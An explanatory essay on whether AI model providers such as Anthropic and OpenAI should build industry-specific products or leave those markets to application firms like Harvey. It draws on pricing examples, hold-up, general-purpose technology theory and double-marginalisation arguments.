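# Should AI Model Companies Build Products for Particular Industries or Leave Them to Their Customers?

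## What model providers sell, and what counts as a vertical product

A model provider is a company that trains general AI models and sells access to them. Many of its customers are application firms, which are software companies that build a product on the model for lawyers, doctors or programmers and sell it under their own name. Since 2025 the providers have increasingly made products for the same professions themselves, so an application firm may now compete with its own supplier for clients. Whether providers should do this or leave these industries to their customers is a question of both business strategy and competition policy.

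The question arises because the models are general. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes a foundation model as a large AI model that firms can adapt to many uses, and that is expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. The same model can check a contract, write a program or summarise a medical file, so no technical boundary keeps a provider out of any industry.

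Three providers dominate sales to businesses. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of a $37 billion market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and Google is among Brookings' donors, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.) Meta and xAI also train models but have much smaller shares. Application firms can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several Chinese developers release such models, including Zhipu, which developed GLM-5. A firm that runs one on its own machines pays for the computing but usually owes the developer nothing for each request.

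The application firms are more varied. Some are start-ups that serve a single profession, such as Harvey and Legora in law. Cursor and Replit make programming tools. Older companies with their own customers and data, such as Thomson Reuters in legal research and Canva in design, have added models to existing products. These firms can switch model providers. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, relays reporting that deep discounts from OpenAI drew customers including Replit and the business-software company Rippling away from Anthropic.

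### One request, from the law firm to the model and back

Harvey is a good example because it documents how it works in some detail. It launched in 2022. According to a co-founder quoted in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026), it now has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue.

Suppose a lawyer uploads a credit agreement to Harvey and asks which clauses would let the lender demand early repayment. On its help pages, Harvey (2026) explains what happens next:

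- A planning model, which the company likens to a partner in a law firm, breaks the request into sub-tasks and picks a model for each.
- Harvey's software sends each sub-task, with the text it needs, through an API: the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and pays by use. Some requests go straight to the model's developer and others to a cloud company that hosts the model.
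- The model processes the text in small units called tokens, often a word or part of a word. Its context window sets how many it can take in at once, which matters for a long agreement. It sends its answer back, also in tokens.
- The planning model combines the partial answers into one reply, with citations to the uploaded document.

A single question can take dozens or even hundreds of these steps. The lawyer sees one answer.

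A model's harness is the software around it that gives it tools, files, instructions and checks, and a large part of what Harvey sells is a harness for legal work. The models inside it are partly interchangeable. Grupen (2026), writing for Harvey in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, says the company matches models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to different tasks and can reroute work when one provider has an outage. That is a sales pitch, but Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026), which names the outside firms that may handle a client's data, confirms the variety of suppliers. It includes all three model providers, Microsoft and Amazon as cloud hosts, and LexisNexis for legal research.

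### Who pays whom

A law firm pays Harvey a fixed fee for each lawyer who has an account (a "seat"). Harvey doesn't publish its prices, but the research company Sacra puts the starting price at about $1,200 per lawyer per month on a twelve-month commitment. *Harvey AI pricing*, published by Harvey's competitor LEGALFLY, gives a range from $288 a month for some in-house legal staff to $2,400 in a quote that one buyer described, which included LexisNexis material.

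Harvey pays the providers by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest widely available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, a 60,000-token credit agreement costs 48 cents to process once, and a 2,000-token answer costs 8 cents. If the harness sent the whole agreement to the model a hundred times to answer one question, the input alone would cost $48. Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text it has kept ready from an earlier call, which would reduce the cost of those hundred passes to less than $2. The cost of a question therefore depends heavily on how the harness is designed. These figures are only illustrative, since Harvey uses a mix of models and The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI give customers discounts.

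If the request went through a cloud company, that company keeps a share of the payment, but Anthropic counts the full amount as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The provider must also pay for computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Google has three roles in this chain, since it sells its own models to Harvey, hosts Anthropic's models and rents computers to Anthropic.

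Rising usage can hurt Harvey's margin, because its income depends on the number of lawyers and its costs depend on how much text they put through the models. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) cites Harvey's president for the fourteenfold rise in usage. Darth Sahara's *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that rising token use took Harvey's gross margin from 50% to −50%, so the company was spending $1.50 to deliver the service for every dollar of revenue. Switching to its own model brought the margin back above zero. Harvey still charges by the seat, according to Law360's *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate*. Radiant Law's *Legal has a token problem* notes that its rival Legora announced in June 2026 that it would bill by use for a new product.

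A law firm can also buy directly from the model provider instead of using Harvey. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, business users of Claude who do not write code spend an average of under $75 a month. That figure is not directly comparable with the $1,200 for a Harvey seat, because it covers office workers of every kind, many of them presumably light users, while a Harvey seat pays for a legal harness and its maintenance.

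### From a general assistant to a business in the industry

A horizontal product, such as a general chat assistant, is meant for users in every industry. A vertical product, such as contract review software for lawyers, is made for one industry or profession. A platform is a product on which other firms build their own products, and a complementor is a firm whose product works with a platform and makes it more valuable. Economists use the term "entry" when a platform's owner launches a product in a market that its complementors already serve.

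In these terms, Claude is a platform and Harvey is one of its complementors, though the roles overlap in practice. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes Harvey as a platform in its own right. Thomson Reuters and Anthropic are suppliers to each other. Thomson Reuters has rebuilt its legal assistant, CoCounsel, with Anthropic's software kit for agents, and Claude's users can now use CoCounsel from inside Claude.

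A provider can approach an industry by degrees. The list below runs roughly from the smallest commitment to the largest.

- A general assistant. Anthropic sells Claude by subscription to individuals and organisations of all kinds. A lawyer can paste a contract into it even if nobody at Anthropic had contracts in mind.
- A tool for one kind of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is the best-known case. It specialises by task, since programmers work in every industry.
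- Instructions and connectors packaged for an industry. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced 12 legal plugins and more than 20 connectors in May. A connector links the model to an outside system, such as a law firm's document store. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, for example a company's rules for reviewing confidentiality agreements, and a plugin bundles skills and connectors for one role. The model underneath stays the same.
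- A dedicated product with its own sales team. Tunguz, a venture investor with a stake in how software markets develop, writes that OpenAI has set up a healthcare and life sciences business with its own salespeople and engineers, and that Anthropic has account executives for healthcare, insurance and the US government.
- Engineers placed inside client firms. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other specialists, who join clients' staff and build systems around their data and procedures. By July a second purchase was to bring the total to hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).
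- A business in the industry itself. Here the provider would develop drugs, say, instead of selling software to drug companies. The evidence on Anthropic is thin: 龙玥, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article that draws on reporting by The Information, mentions in passing that the company has moved into AI-driven drug development. Alphabet, Google's parent, offers a plainer case in Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company it founded in 2021.

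Providers do not have to take these in order. For example, OpenAI's engineers can build a system for one retailer even if OpenAI has never sold a product for retail.

### Why people disagree about what is vertical

Specialists disagree on how to classify Anthropic's legal tools. Legaltech Hub's *Claude for Legal by Anthropic* lists them as a configuration of Claude that runs inside the existing apps. *AI and the legal profession* (2026), by the Australian law firm Allens, describes the first, smaller release in February as a general model with legal workflows on top that does not yet match the depth of specialist tools. Three months later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) treated Anthropic as trying to become a direct provider of legal technology, but also grouped Claude with the general-purpose tools that compete against products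 "built for lawyers by smaller companies".

All of these descriptions are fair, because "vertical" is a matter of degree. Much of the argument over whether providers should "go vertical" comes from people having different steps in mind. A defender may be thinking of a folder of instructions that any law firm could have written for itself, while a critic may be thinking of two hundred engineers in a client's offices, or of a provider that runs its own drug company. "Staying out" is just as vague. Staying out of law entirely would mean stopping the assistant from answering legal questions, which is rarely what people mean when they say a provider should leave law to others.

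More precisely, the question is how far along this range a provider should go in a given market, and under what limits. The answers run from selling only access, to entering a few markets on stated terms, to building products wherever the provider sees demand.

The answer may also depend on whose interests count. Suppose Anthropic's legal tools became good enough that a law firm could drop Harvey. The law firm would save money, at least at first. Harvey would lose a client and might move its purchases to OpenAI, in which case Anthropic would gain a subscription but lose a much larger buyer of tokens. The customers are therefore two groups with opposed interests, the application firms and the businesses that use the finished products. The public also has a stake in prices, quality, and whether anyone still finds it worthwhile to build the next specialised product. Vipra and Korinek warned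 that model producers could extend their market power into uses where competition would otherwise keep prices down and service good. Brookings sees a danger that providers will degrade or cut off rivals' access to their models, but it opposes banning providers from application markets because they bring skills and resources that can benefit application users.

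## The case for leaving the niches to customers

The most restrained strategy for a provider is to sell horizontal products and access to its models, and to leave each niche (the market for one vertical product, such as software for insurance underwriters) to application firms. Supporters claim that a provider earns more in the long run this way, because its income depends on how many good products other firms build on its models.

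Economists worked out most of the theory before anyone sold access to a language model, so applying it to Anthropic or OpenAI is an inference they did not draw. Investors are prominent among those who make the case about AI directly. In *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road*, Schmidt (2026) argues on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that specialised companies can do well outside the few markets where model providers concentrate. Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* predicts thousands of successful AI products from many companies, instead of one system that does everything. Both firms back AI start-ups and stand to lose money if the providers take over the start-ups' markets. They are also writing for founders, and telling a founder that a company like Harvey can survive competition from Anthropic does not show that Anthropic would do better not to compete,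 which is a separate claim that has to be supported by the economic theory.

### Why both sides invest too little

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the semiconductor chip, is used in many sectors and gains value from further invention in each of them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995), which analysed inventors' incentives. In their theory, the maker of the technology chooses how good to make it, and inventors in each sector choose how far to develop their applications. Improvements by either make further improvements by the other more worthwhile.

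Neither the model provider nor its customers collect the full value of their own work, so either may pass up a project that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a better model would cost a provider 100 to develop and be worth 3 to each of 50 industries, or 150 in all. If the provider can collect only half of that value in fees, it receives 75 and doesn't go ahead. A legal software firm may likewise drop an idea that costs 10 and adds 14 of value if half of that value would go to the provider in fees and to law firms in lower prices.

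A good legal product also helps hospitals and engineers, because it increases demand for models and so gives the provider a reason to improve them. The legal software firm earns nothing from that benefit and ignores it when deciding what to build. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that when a technology's supplier and the firms that build on it deal at arm's length, both invest too little and too late.

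Anything that makes application firms more reluctant to invest therefore worsens an existing shortage, and the provider shares the loss. The loss can be large because much of the value of a general technology comes from what others do with it. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, argues that information technology is worth little until someone invents useful applications, and that some of these are themselves remarkable inventions.

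The same theory is also an argument for the other side, since a company that owned both the model and the application would count the gains from both. But one company would have to own the applications in every industry to remove the whole problem.

### When a general supplier should stay general

Pillai and Kim, in *General Purpose Technologies, Specialization, and Output Growth*, offer a way to measure whether a specialised supplier makes sense. They divide what the supplier would spend on research for N customers by what those customers would spend in total if each did the work alone, and call the ratio r(N). Their "coefficient of technological generality" is the percentage change in r(N) when N rises by 1%. If it is negative, the supplier's advantage grows with each new customer. In their model, firms then prefer to buy from a specialist in the long run, and output grows faster.

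Suppose that each firm working alone would spend 10, of which 8 goes on problems that all the firms share and 2 on adapting the result to its own trade. A specialist solves the shared problems once. With ten customers it spends 8 + 20 = 28, or 28% of the 100 they would spend separately. With a hundred customers it spends 208 instead of 1,000, or about 21%. Pillai and Kim cite the American machine-tool industry of the 19th century. Makers of firearms, bicycles and sewing machines all had to cut metal, and machine shops attached to textile and arms factories found methods that worked across these trades. Many of the shops became independent suppliers.

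All of the saving in the example comes from the shared 8. The specialist has no special advantage in the other 2, which roughly make up a vertical product. But it isn't always obvious which part a task belongs to. Document search and citation checking may look like legal work, but accountants and doctors need them too, so a provider could reasonably build them once for everybody.

In *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998) argued that whether suppliers of this kind flourish depends on how demand is distributed across markets. Demand is "broad" when buyers are spread over many markets of similar size, which favours a general supplier that sells to all of them. It is "deep" when most buyers are in a few large markets, which favours technology made for those markets.

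*Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) extended this to firms that choose both how general to make their technology and whether to sell it or enter the markets that use it. Generality and selling go together when making the technology more general adds more to the profits from selling than to the profits from entry. Demand across many markets favours selling, because a firm needs separate sales staff, production and expertise for each market it enters, while a supplier can reach another market without most of these.

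The researchers tested this idea on American laser firms between 1993 and 2001, when some states introduced rules that raised the cost of making finished laser systems relative to the lasers inside them. Firms with no existing business in finished systems became 10.5 percentage points more likely to develop general lasers and only sell them to others (a result that narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance), while firms that already had such a business hardly changed. The probability rose by 12.8 points where potential buyers were spread more evenly across markets and fell by 8.5 points where they were more concentrated. A manager at one laser company told the researchers that it did not need to move into systems.

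The study measures what firms chose, which may not have been the most profitable option, and well-known companies have made either choice. Conti and colleagues mention Echelon, which made a control system for use in lifts, cars and factories but entered none of those markets. 3M, by contrast, used its knowledge of adhesives to enter home improvement, office supplies and healthcare.

The theory supports AI providers staying out of most industries, but probably not programming, which looks like a deep market. It also fits the providers less well than it once did. A firm without sales staff or specialists in an industry has good reason to remain a supplier, but OpenAI now has a healthcare sales team and hundreds of engineers to place with clients. The more such staff a provider has, the less it costs to enter the next market.

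### Earning from whichever customer wins

A provider that stays out of a niche can sell to every rival in it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this with one provider and two competing application firms, such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters. The provider first sets a fee for each use of the model and a fee for fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own data. The application firms then decide how much data to train on, which determines the quality of their products. Finally, the firms set their prices, and users choose between the products.

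If p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices and q₁ and q₂ the quality of their products, the demand for the first firm's product is

d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

and the second firm's demand has the same form with the numbers swapped. The two θ terms measure how readily users switch to a cheaper or a better product. When we add the two demands together, these terms cancel, because every user whom one firm wins from the other leaves the total unchanged. Say that θₚ is 2 and the first firm cuts its price by 0.1. Its own demand rises by 0.3 and its rival's falls by 0.2. The provider collects a fee on every use, so it gains from the net increase of 0.1 and is indifferent to the 0.2 that changed hands.

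How the two firms compete still matters to the provider, because it affects how much they spend on improving their products. Qian and colleagues find the following:

- When users become more sensitive to quality, the provider's profit always rises. The application firms buy more fine-tuning, and their better products attract more use. Their own profits always fall, since they spend more on data and the provider raises its fine-tuning fee.
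- When users become more sensitive to price, the effect on the provider can go either way. Lower prices bring more use, but thinner margins give the application firms less reason to pay for improvements. If competition over quality is already strong, the second effect is larger and the provider loses. The application firms may even gain, because the provider can respond by cutting its fees.

So a provider that never enters a niche can still prosper at its customers' expense. But the model doesn't include entry, so we can't use it to judge whether staying neutral earns more than competing would. It also has only one provider, while in a market with several, a provider gains from whoever wins only if the winner uses its models. If a rival that relied entirely on Google's models took Harvey's clients, Anthropic would lose the fees.

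### Why application firms may not believe a promise

Hold-up is the risk that a firm invests relying on a partner that later takes the gains. Application firms face this risk because they invest heavily before they earn much. Qian and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters put 4,000 hours of work by lawyers, other specialists and engineers into preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning. It can't recover those hours if its model supplier launches a competing product.

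An invented example shows how this can hurt the provider too. In each of 100 niches, one application firm could build a product. The cost of building is spread evenly across the niches from 0 to 25. Once the product exists, it earns the application firm 25 if the provider leaves the niche alone and 4 if the provider enters. The provider earns 6 in access fees from a niche it leaves alone and 14 from one it enters.

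If everyone knows the provider will never enter, each application firm can expect to earn 25, which covers even the highest building cost. All 100 firms build, and the provider earns 100 × 6 = 600. If everyone expects the provider to enter, only firms with costs of 4 or less build. These are 4/25 of the total, or 16 firms, and the provider earns 16 × 14 = 224.

The provider would therefore like everyone to believe that it will stay out. But once an application firm has spent the money to build a product, entering that niche raises the provider's payoff from 6 to 14. The same is true in every niche. The table gives the totals for each combination of what application firms expect and what the provider then does.

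| Application firms expect | The provider | Products built | Provider earns | Application firms earn, after building costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | stays out | 100 | 600 | 1,250 |
| No entry | enters every niche | 100 | 1,400 | −850 |
| Entry | stays out | 16 | 96 | 368 |
| Entry | enters every niche | 16 | 224 | 32 |

Whatever the application firms expect, the provider earns more by entering. They can work this out before they build, so a bare promise to stay out does not persuade them, and the likely outcome is the last row. The provider earns 376 less than if it could have tied its own hands, the application firms earn almost nothing, and 84 products never exist. (Entering a small share of the niches, at a rate announced in advance, would earn the provider slightly more than never entering, but application firms have no more reason to believe that promise.)

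Concern for its reputation can help a provider keep a promise to stay out of its customers' niches. Suppose that 100 new niches open every year, and that application firms never trust the provider again after it breaks its promise. Entering every niche brings in an extra 800 in the first year and costs 376 in each year after that, so the provider is worse off overall by the third year of mistrust. A company that plans ten years ahead would keep its promise, but one that needs to show investors rapid growth, or doubts it will still have a leading model in three years, might not.

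This also assumes that outsiders can tell when the provider has broken its promise, but Anthropic and Harvey, for example, might disagree about whether a set of legal plugins counts as entering the legal market.

Foundation Capital advises application firms to be "Switzerland" and use whichever supplier's model does each part of the job best. Schmidt counts this as an advantage over the providers, which will not send a task to a competitor's model even when it would do the job better. Using several suppliers protects an application firm if one of them raises its prices or cuts off access, but it is less useful if one of them enters the firm's market. If Anthropic launches a competing legal product, Harvey can move all its purchases to OpenAI, but it will still be competing with Anthropic for law firms. In the example, its earnings would still fall from 25 to 4.

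### Would application firms really stop building?

The example has one provider, but in practice application firms face several. Suppose Anthropic stayed out of insurance but OpenAI and Google both entered. An insurance start-up would still expect to earn something closer to 4 than to 25, so Anthropic's restraint would lead to few extra products. If all three entered, the start-up could not switch to one that didn't compete with it. Start-ups with low enough costs would still build products and keep buying models. Anthropic's choice is then like the one in the bottom half of the table, where staying out earns 96 and entering earns 224.

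This objection is serious because it makes the benefits of restraint depend on what competitors do. The providers can't easily agree to stay out of certain markets, since such an agreement would probably break competition law. A single provider that earned trust might still gain a larger share of access sales by attracting the customers most worried about entry. But it would be taking those customers from other providers, and most of the 84 missing products would still be missing.

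The effect of a provider's entry also depends on whether it buys the application firm or competes with it, because a purchase gives the firm's founders some return. If the provider in the example always paid 15 for the existing product, firms with building costs of up to 15 would go ahead, which is 60 firms instead of 16. OpenAI's deal for the consultancy Tomoro is weak evidence of what a provider would pay for a software company in a niche.

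Another reply is that most niches are too small for a provider to enter profitably. The example assumes that entry is free, but Conti and colleagues stress that each new market requires its own investment. If entering a niche cost the provider 10, it would not enter to gain 8. Application firms could foresee this, so all 100 would build without any promise. In a niche twice as large, the gain would be 16 and entry would be profitable. This suggests that hold-up is mainly a problem in large markets, such as law or medicine, and that a company making software for funeral homes faces little risk of it.

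That protection weakens as entry gets cheaper. If the cost fell from 10 to 5, every niche in the example would be worth entering again. A plugin for one profession costs much less than a dedicated sales team, and providers can use their own models to write the software. A plugin may also do less damage to the application firm, in which case the 4 in the example is too low.

### The argument from focus

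A provider might also do better to stay out because it would be bad at building industry products. Schmidt concedes programming, writing and image generation to the providers, along with assistants that connect to common office software, because these products improve whenever the underlying model does. He argues that outside this "yellow brick road", the value lies more in the software around the model. He compares searching a company's files with revising a contract to follow three years of a law firm's precedents. If the search goes wrong, the user can ask again. The revision takes dozens of steps, a partner has to approve it, and a lawyer may have to defend it in court.

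Much of the knowledge that such work requires isn't on the public internet. Aman Gour, the head of the insurance software company FurtherAI, gives an example in Schmidt's essay. Two insurers may appear to follow the same path from application to quote to policy, but differ in which risks they pass to a senior underwriter, which of two conflicting rules wins, and when a person has to sign off. Some of this is in manuals and some of it is only in the habits of the staff. Prabhav Jain of 11x, which sells AI for sales teams, describes a rule that sounds trivial: don't send a sales pitch to an existing customer. It becomes difficult when the customer has dozens of subsidiaries and the database lists only the parent company. Jain estimates that about half of any real workflow is ordinary software, which a provider is no better at writing than anyone else. (Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both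 companies, so these are sellers describing why buyers need them.)

Each field also has its own regulations. A product for American hospitals has to comply with the health-privacy law HIPAA, one for brokers with the rules of financial regulators, and one for insurers with the laws of each state. Schmidt says buyers want a supplier that will accept responsibility for compliance in the contract. A provider that sells only access to its models can leave much of this to the application firm. If it sells the finished product, it becomes the obvious company to sue when an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, and it has far more to lose than a start-up.

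Staff time is limited as well. In the 100-niche example, the provider gains 8 if a team enters one niche. If the same team could instead improve the model enough to raise access fees by 2% in all 100 niches, the provider would gain 12. The argument about computing power is less clear. A provider short of computing power can't serve both its own legal product and all of its customers, but if the legal product earns more per token, the shortage is a reason to build it.

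The main objection is that a rich company can hire the people it lacks. A commenter on a16z, the Andreessen Horowitz newsletter, replied to Schmidt that the providers have enough capital to pursue both general and specialised products. Schmidt treats their multibillion-dollar ventures to place engineers with clients as an admission that better models are not enough. That seems right, but the ventures also give providers a way to learn what he says they don't know. Gour argues that providers don't spend long enough inside an insurer's operations to understand its decisions, but OpenAI's engineers could do so if an insurer hired them for long enough.

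The argument from focus is also in tension with the one from hold-up. If providers are bad at vertical products, application firms should have little to fear from their entry and would keep building. If providers are good at them, hold-up is a danger, but it is harder to argue that customers are better off without the provider's product. The two arguments can both hold only if a provider can do serious damage with a mediocre product. For example, it might include a basic legal tool in a subscription that law firms already pay for. Many firms would then settle for that tool, and a better product would lose the sales it needed to cover its development costs.

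## The case for building the applications too

Supporters of entry think a provider should not sell only access to its models, because they expect rival models to become so alike that access earns little, while the products people work in every day stay profitable. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, advises model companies to control the user interface, even if they have to resell other companies' models through it. Narayanan and Kapur, two researchers at Princeton, make the argument most fully in *Up the Stack*, but they present it as a forecast and warn about what it would mean for customers. OpenAI's management appears to hold a similar view, since the company hired a separate chief executive for applications, as the blogger finisky points out in *Foundation Models Plateau, Applications Take Off*.

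### Where the profit goes when models are alike

Suppose two providers sell models that do the same work, and each unit of use costs either of them 20. If one charges 30, the other can take all its customers by charging 29, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches 20. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. Narayanan and Kapur argue that access to models comes unusually close to meeting its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models that perform similarly and cost similar amounts to develop, and routing software lets customers switch between them easily. Open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of work. Prices are already moving this way, according to data from the spending platform Ramp that Fortune (2026) reported in September.

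In *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*, Kshirsagar (2026), a lawyer who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, treats Apple's decision to use Google's Gemini models in Siri as another sign that models may be becoming a commodity. He notes that Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year for Gemini, while Google pays Apple $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. If good models were scarce, he reasons, Apple would have to pay more. He concludes that if models do become a commodity, the cloud companies building the data centres will need revenue from applications to justify the expense. Brookings applies the same argument to model developers, quoting the market analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote that "applications become the margin layer", meaning the part of the business where profits are made.

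The Apple deal is weak evidence because Apple runs Gemini on its own servers, so the fee doesn't cover most of the computing. Kshirsagar also acknowledges that Apple may have been unable to build a competitive model. In an earlier paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) expected models to become a commodity partly because their capabilities would level off. Capabilities have not leveled off, but the argument doesn't depend on that, since models can improve very quickly and still be interchangeable if all the leading ones improve at about the same pace.

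History gives some support to the idea that infrastructure owners miss out on the profits their infrastructure makes possible. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, explains why American railways could not capture the gains they made possible for farmers. They charged by weight and distance instead of by the value of the crop, they couldn't see which farms were doing well, and they didn't have the skills to run a farm. Electricity and telecoms companies had similar difficulties. An AI company has fewer of them, because it can see which of its customers' products are growing and can build its own software. Kshirsagar blames regulation for much of the railways' trouble, while Narayanan and Kapur think competition would have reduced the railways' profits anyway. If Kshirsagar is right, unregulated AI companies might do better than the railways even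 if they only sell access to their models.

Profits lost on models also won't necessarily turn up in applications. Amit Joshi, a professor at IMD Business School, argues in Fortune (2026) that the advantage moves to whichever company has the most capital. RBC Wealth Management's *The commoditization of AI models and compute* suggests that the winners could be businesses that use AI well rather than those that sell it. Applications can become commodities too. If AI makes software cheap to write, a rival can copy a contract-review product about as easily as a customer can switch models. Kshirsagar himself calls the move into applications "a hard road".

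### Two firms, two margins

An older argument for owning both the model and the application is that users gain as well, because it avoids double marginalisation, the higher price and lower sales that result when two firms in a chain each add a profit margin. Suppose that users of a legal product buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and that running the model costs 20 per unit. For simplicity, assume the application has no other costs.

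If one company makes both, its profit is (P − 20)(100 − P). This is highest when P is 60, halfway between the cost of 20 and the price of 100 at which nobody buys. The company then sells 40 units at a profit of 40 each, for a total of 1,600.

Now suppose a provider sells access to a separate application firm at w per unit. The application firm treats w as its cost, so the same halfway rule leads it to charge (100 + w)/2 and sell (100 − w)/2 units. The provider can work this out in advance, so it sets w at 60, which maximizes its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The application firm then charges 80 and sells 20 units. The provider earns 800 and the application firm 400, for a total of 1,200.

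Both firms have chosen sensibly, but together they earn 400 less than a single company would, and users pay 80 instead of 60. This happens because the application firm, when it raises its price, counts the margin it loses on each missing sale but ignores the 40 that the provider loses. Users lose more than the firms do, as their surplus (the value they get above what they pay) falls from 800 to 200.

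A better contract could solve the problem without a merger. If the provider sold access at its cost of 20 and charged a fixed fee of 1,000, the application firm would set its price at 60 and earn 1,600 before the fee and 600 after it. Both firms would do better than before. Discounts for large customers have part of the same effect, because they lower the price of each extra token. But to set the fee, the provider has to guess how much the product will sell, which is difficult for a product that nobody has sold yet.

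### Why a monopolist may not need to enter

Competition among application firms can also remove the second margin. If many of them sell the same legal product, none can charge more than it pays for access. The provider sets the access price at 60, users pay 60, and the provider earns the full 1,600 without writing any legal software. Economists call this the "one monopoly profit" argument. A company that controls one essential part of a product can take the whole monopoly profit through the price of that part, so it gains nothing by monopolising the other part.

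The outcome depends on how much competition there is at each level:

| Providers | Application firms | Access price | User price | Units sold | Providers earn | Application firms earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, which also makes the product | none | – | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | – |
| one | one | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| one | many, with the same product | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| several, with the same model | one | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
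| several, with the same model | many, with the same product | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The argument also implies that a monopolist should welcome better products from other firms. If competing application firms improved the legal product so that users would pay 10 more for each unit, the provider could raise its access price to 65, sell 45 units and earn 2,025. It would earn less if it replaced their products with an inferior one of its own.

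A provider facing a single strong application firm can encourage competitors to that firm instead of becoming one. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* gives the example of IBM, which paid for open-source development because cheaper software increased demand for its consulting. An AI provider could likewise publish a free legal harness that any firm may adapt. This would move the provider from the second row of the table towards the third.

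*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) sets out exceptions to the argument. One is price discrimination, which means charging different customers different prices. Suppose lawyers would buy 10 units at up to 100 each and students would buy 40 units at up to 30 each, with the cost still at 20 per unit. If the provider sets a single price, it earns the most by charging 100, which yields a profit of 800, all from the lawyers. If it sells a legal product at 100 and a general assistant at 30, its profit is 1,200. It can do this only if an application firm can't buy access at 30 and sell to the lawyers at 90, so price discrimination also gives the provider a reason to restrict access.

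Selling the finished product could also let a provider charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved. Narayanan and Kapur link this idea to a remark by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". They think this is unlikely to happen soon, because providers can't yet measure the results and both sides could manipulate the count. For example, a customer might put five problems into one complaint, and the provider might close complaints it hadn't resolved.

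Another exception concerns future competition. An application firm with loyal users can train its own model, as Harvey has done, or help a new provider get established by moving its business there. A provider might accept lower profits today to prevent either outcome.

The main problem with applying the argument to AI is that it assumes a single provider. With several providers selling similar models, the fourth row of the table is closer to the truth, and the application firm gets the 1,600, which illustrates Kedrosky's claim. But in that row access already sells at cost, so there is no double margin for a merger to remove. Supporters of entry therefore can't fully rely on both arguments in the same market, because double marginalisation matters only where providers have the power to charge well above cost, and the commodity argument is that they are losing that power.

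Launching a legal product doesn't guarantee a provider the 1,600 either. If the product is identical to the existing one, the two companies compete until the price falls to 20 and neither earns anything (the fifth row). To make money, the provider needs a product that is better than its customers' products or that users find hard to leave.

### Learning where the model fails

A provider that builds its own application might make a better product because it can learn from how people use it. When a lawyer asks Harvey to list the risky clauses in a credit agreement, the model's developer processes the request and the answer, but doesn't necessarily find out that a partner deleted one of the items or that an associate gave up and did the work by hand. A company that runs the product can record such corrections. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the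 example of programming assistants, where the firm running the assistant can use records of which suggestions programmers accept or reject to help adapt its model.

The provider can then use what it learns to change both the model and the harness. Suppose a legal assistant often cites the wrong page. An application firm can rewrite the assistant's instructions, add a check or, if the provider allows it, fine-tune the model. A provider with its own assistant can also turn these failures into practice tasks, have the model attempt them with the product's actual tools, score the answers, and adjust the model to make good answers more likely. If a confusing search tool is causing the errors, the provider's engineers can redesign it and train the model to use the new version.

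Small improvements of this kind can matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 30 steps, each of which must go right, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes about 55% of the tasks. At 99% it completes 74%. (This assumes that mistakes are independent of one another and that nobody corrects them along the way.)

According to Tunguz, a provider that controls the interface and chooses a suitable model for each request also collects a record of those choices, which can reduce the cost of training later models.

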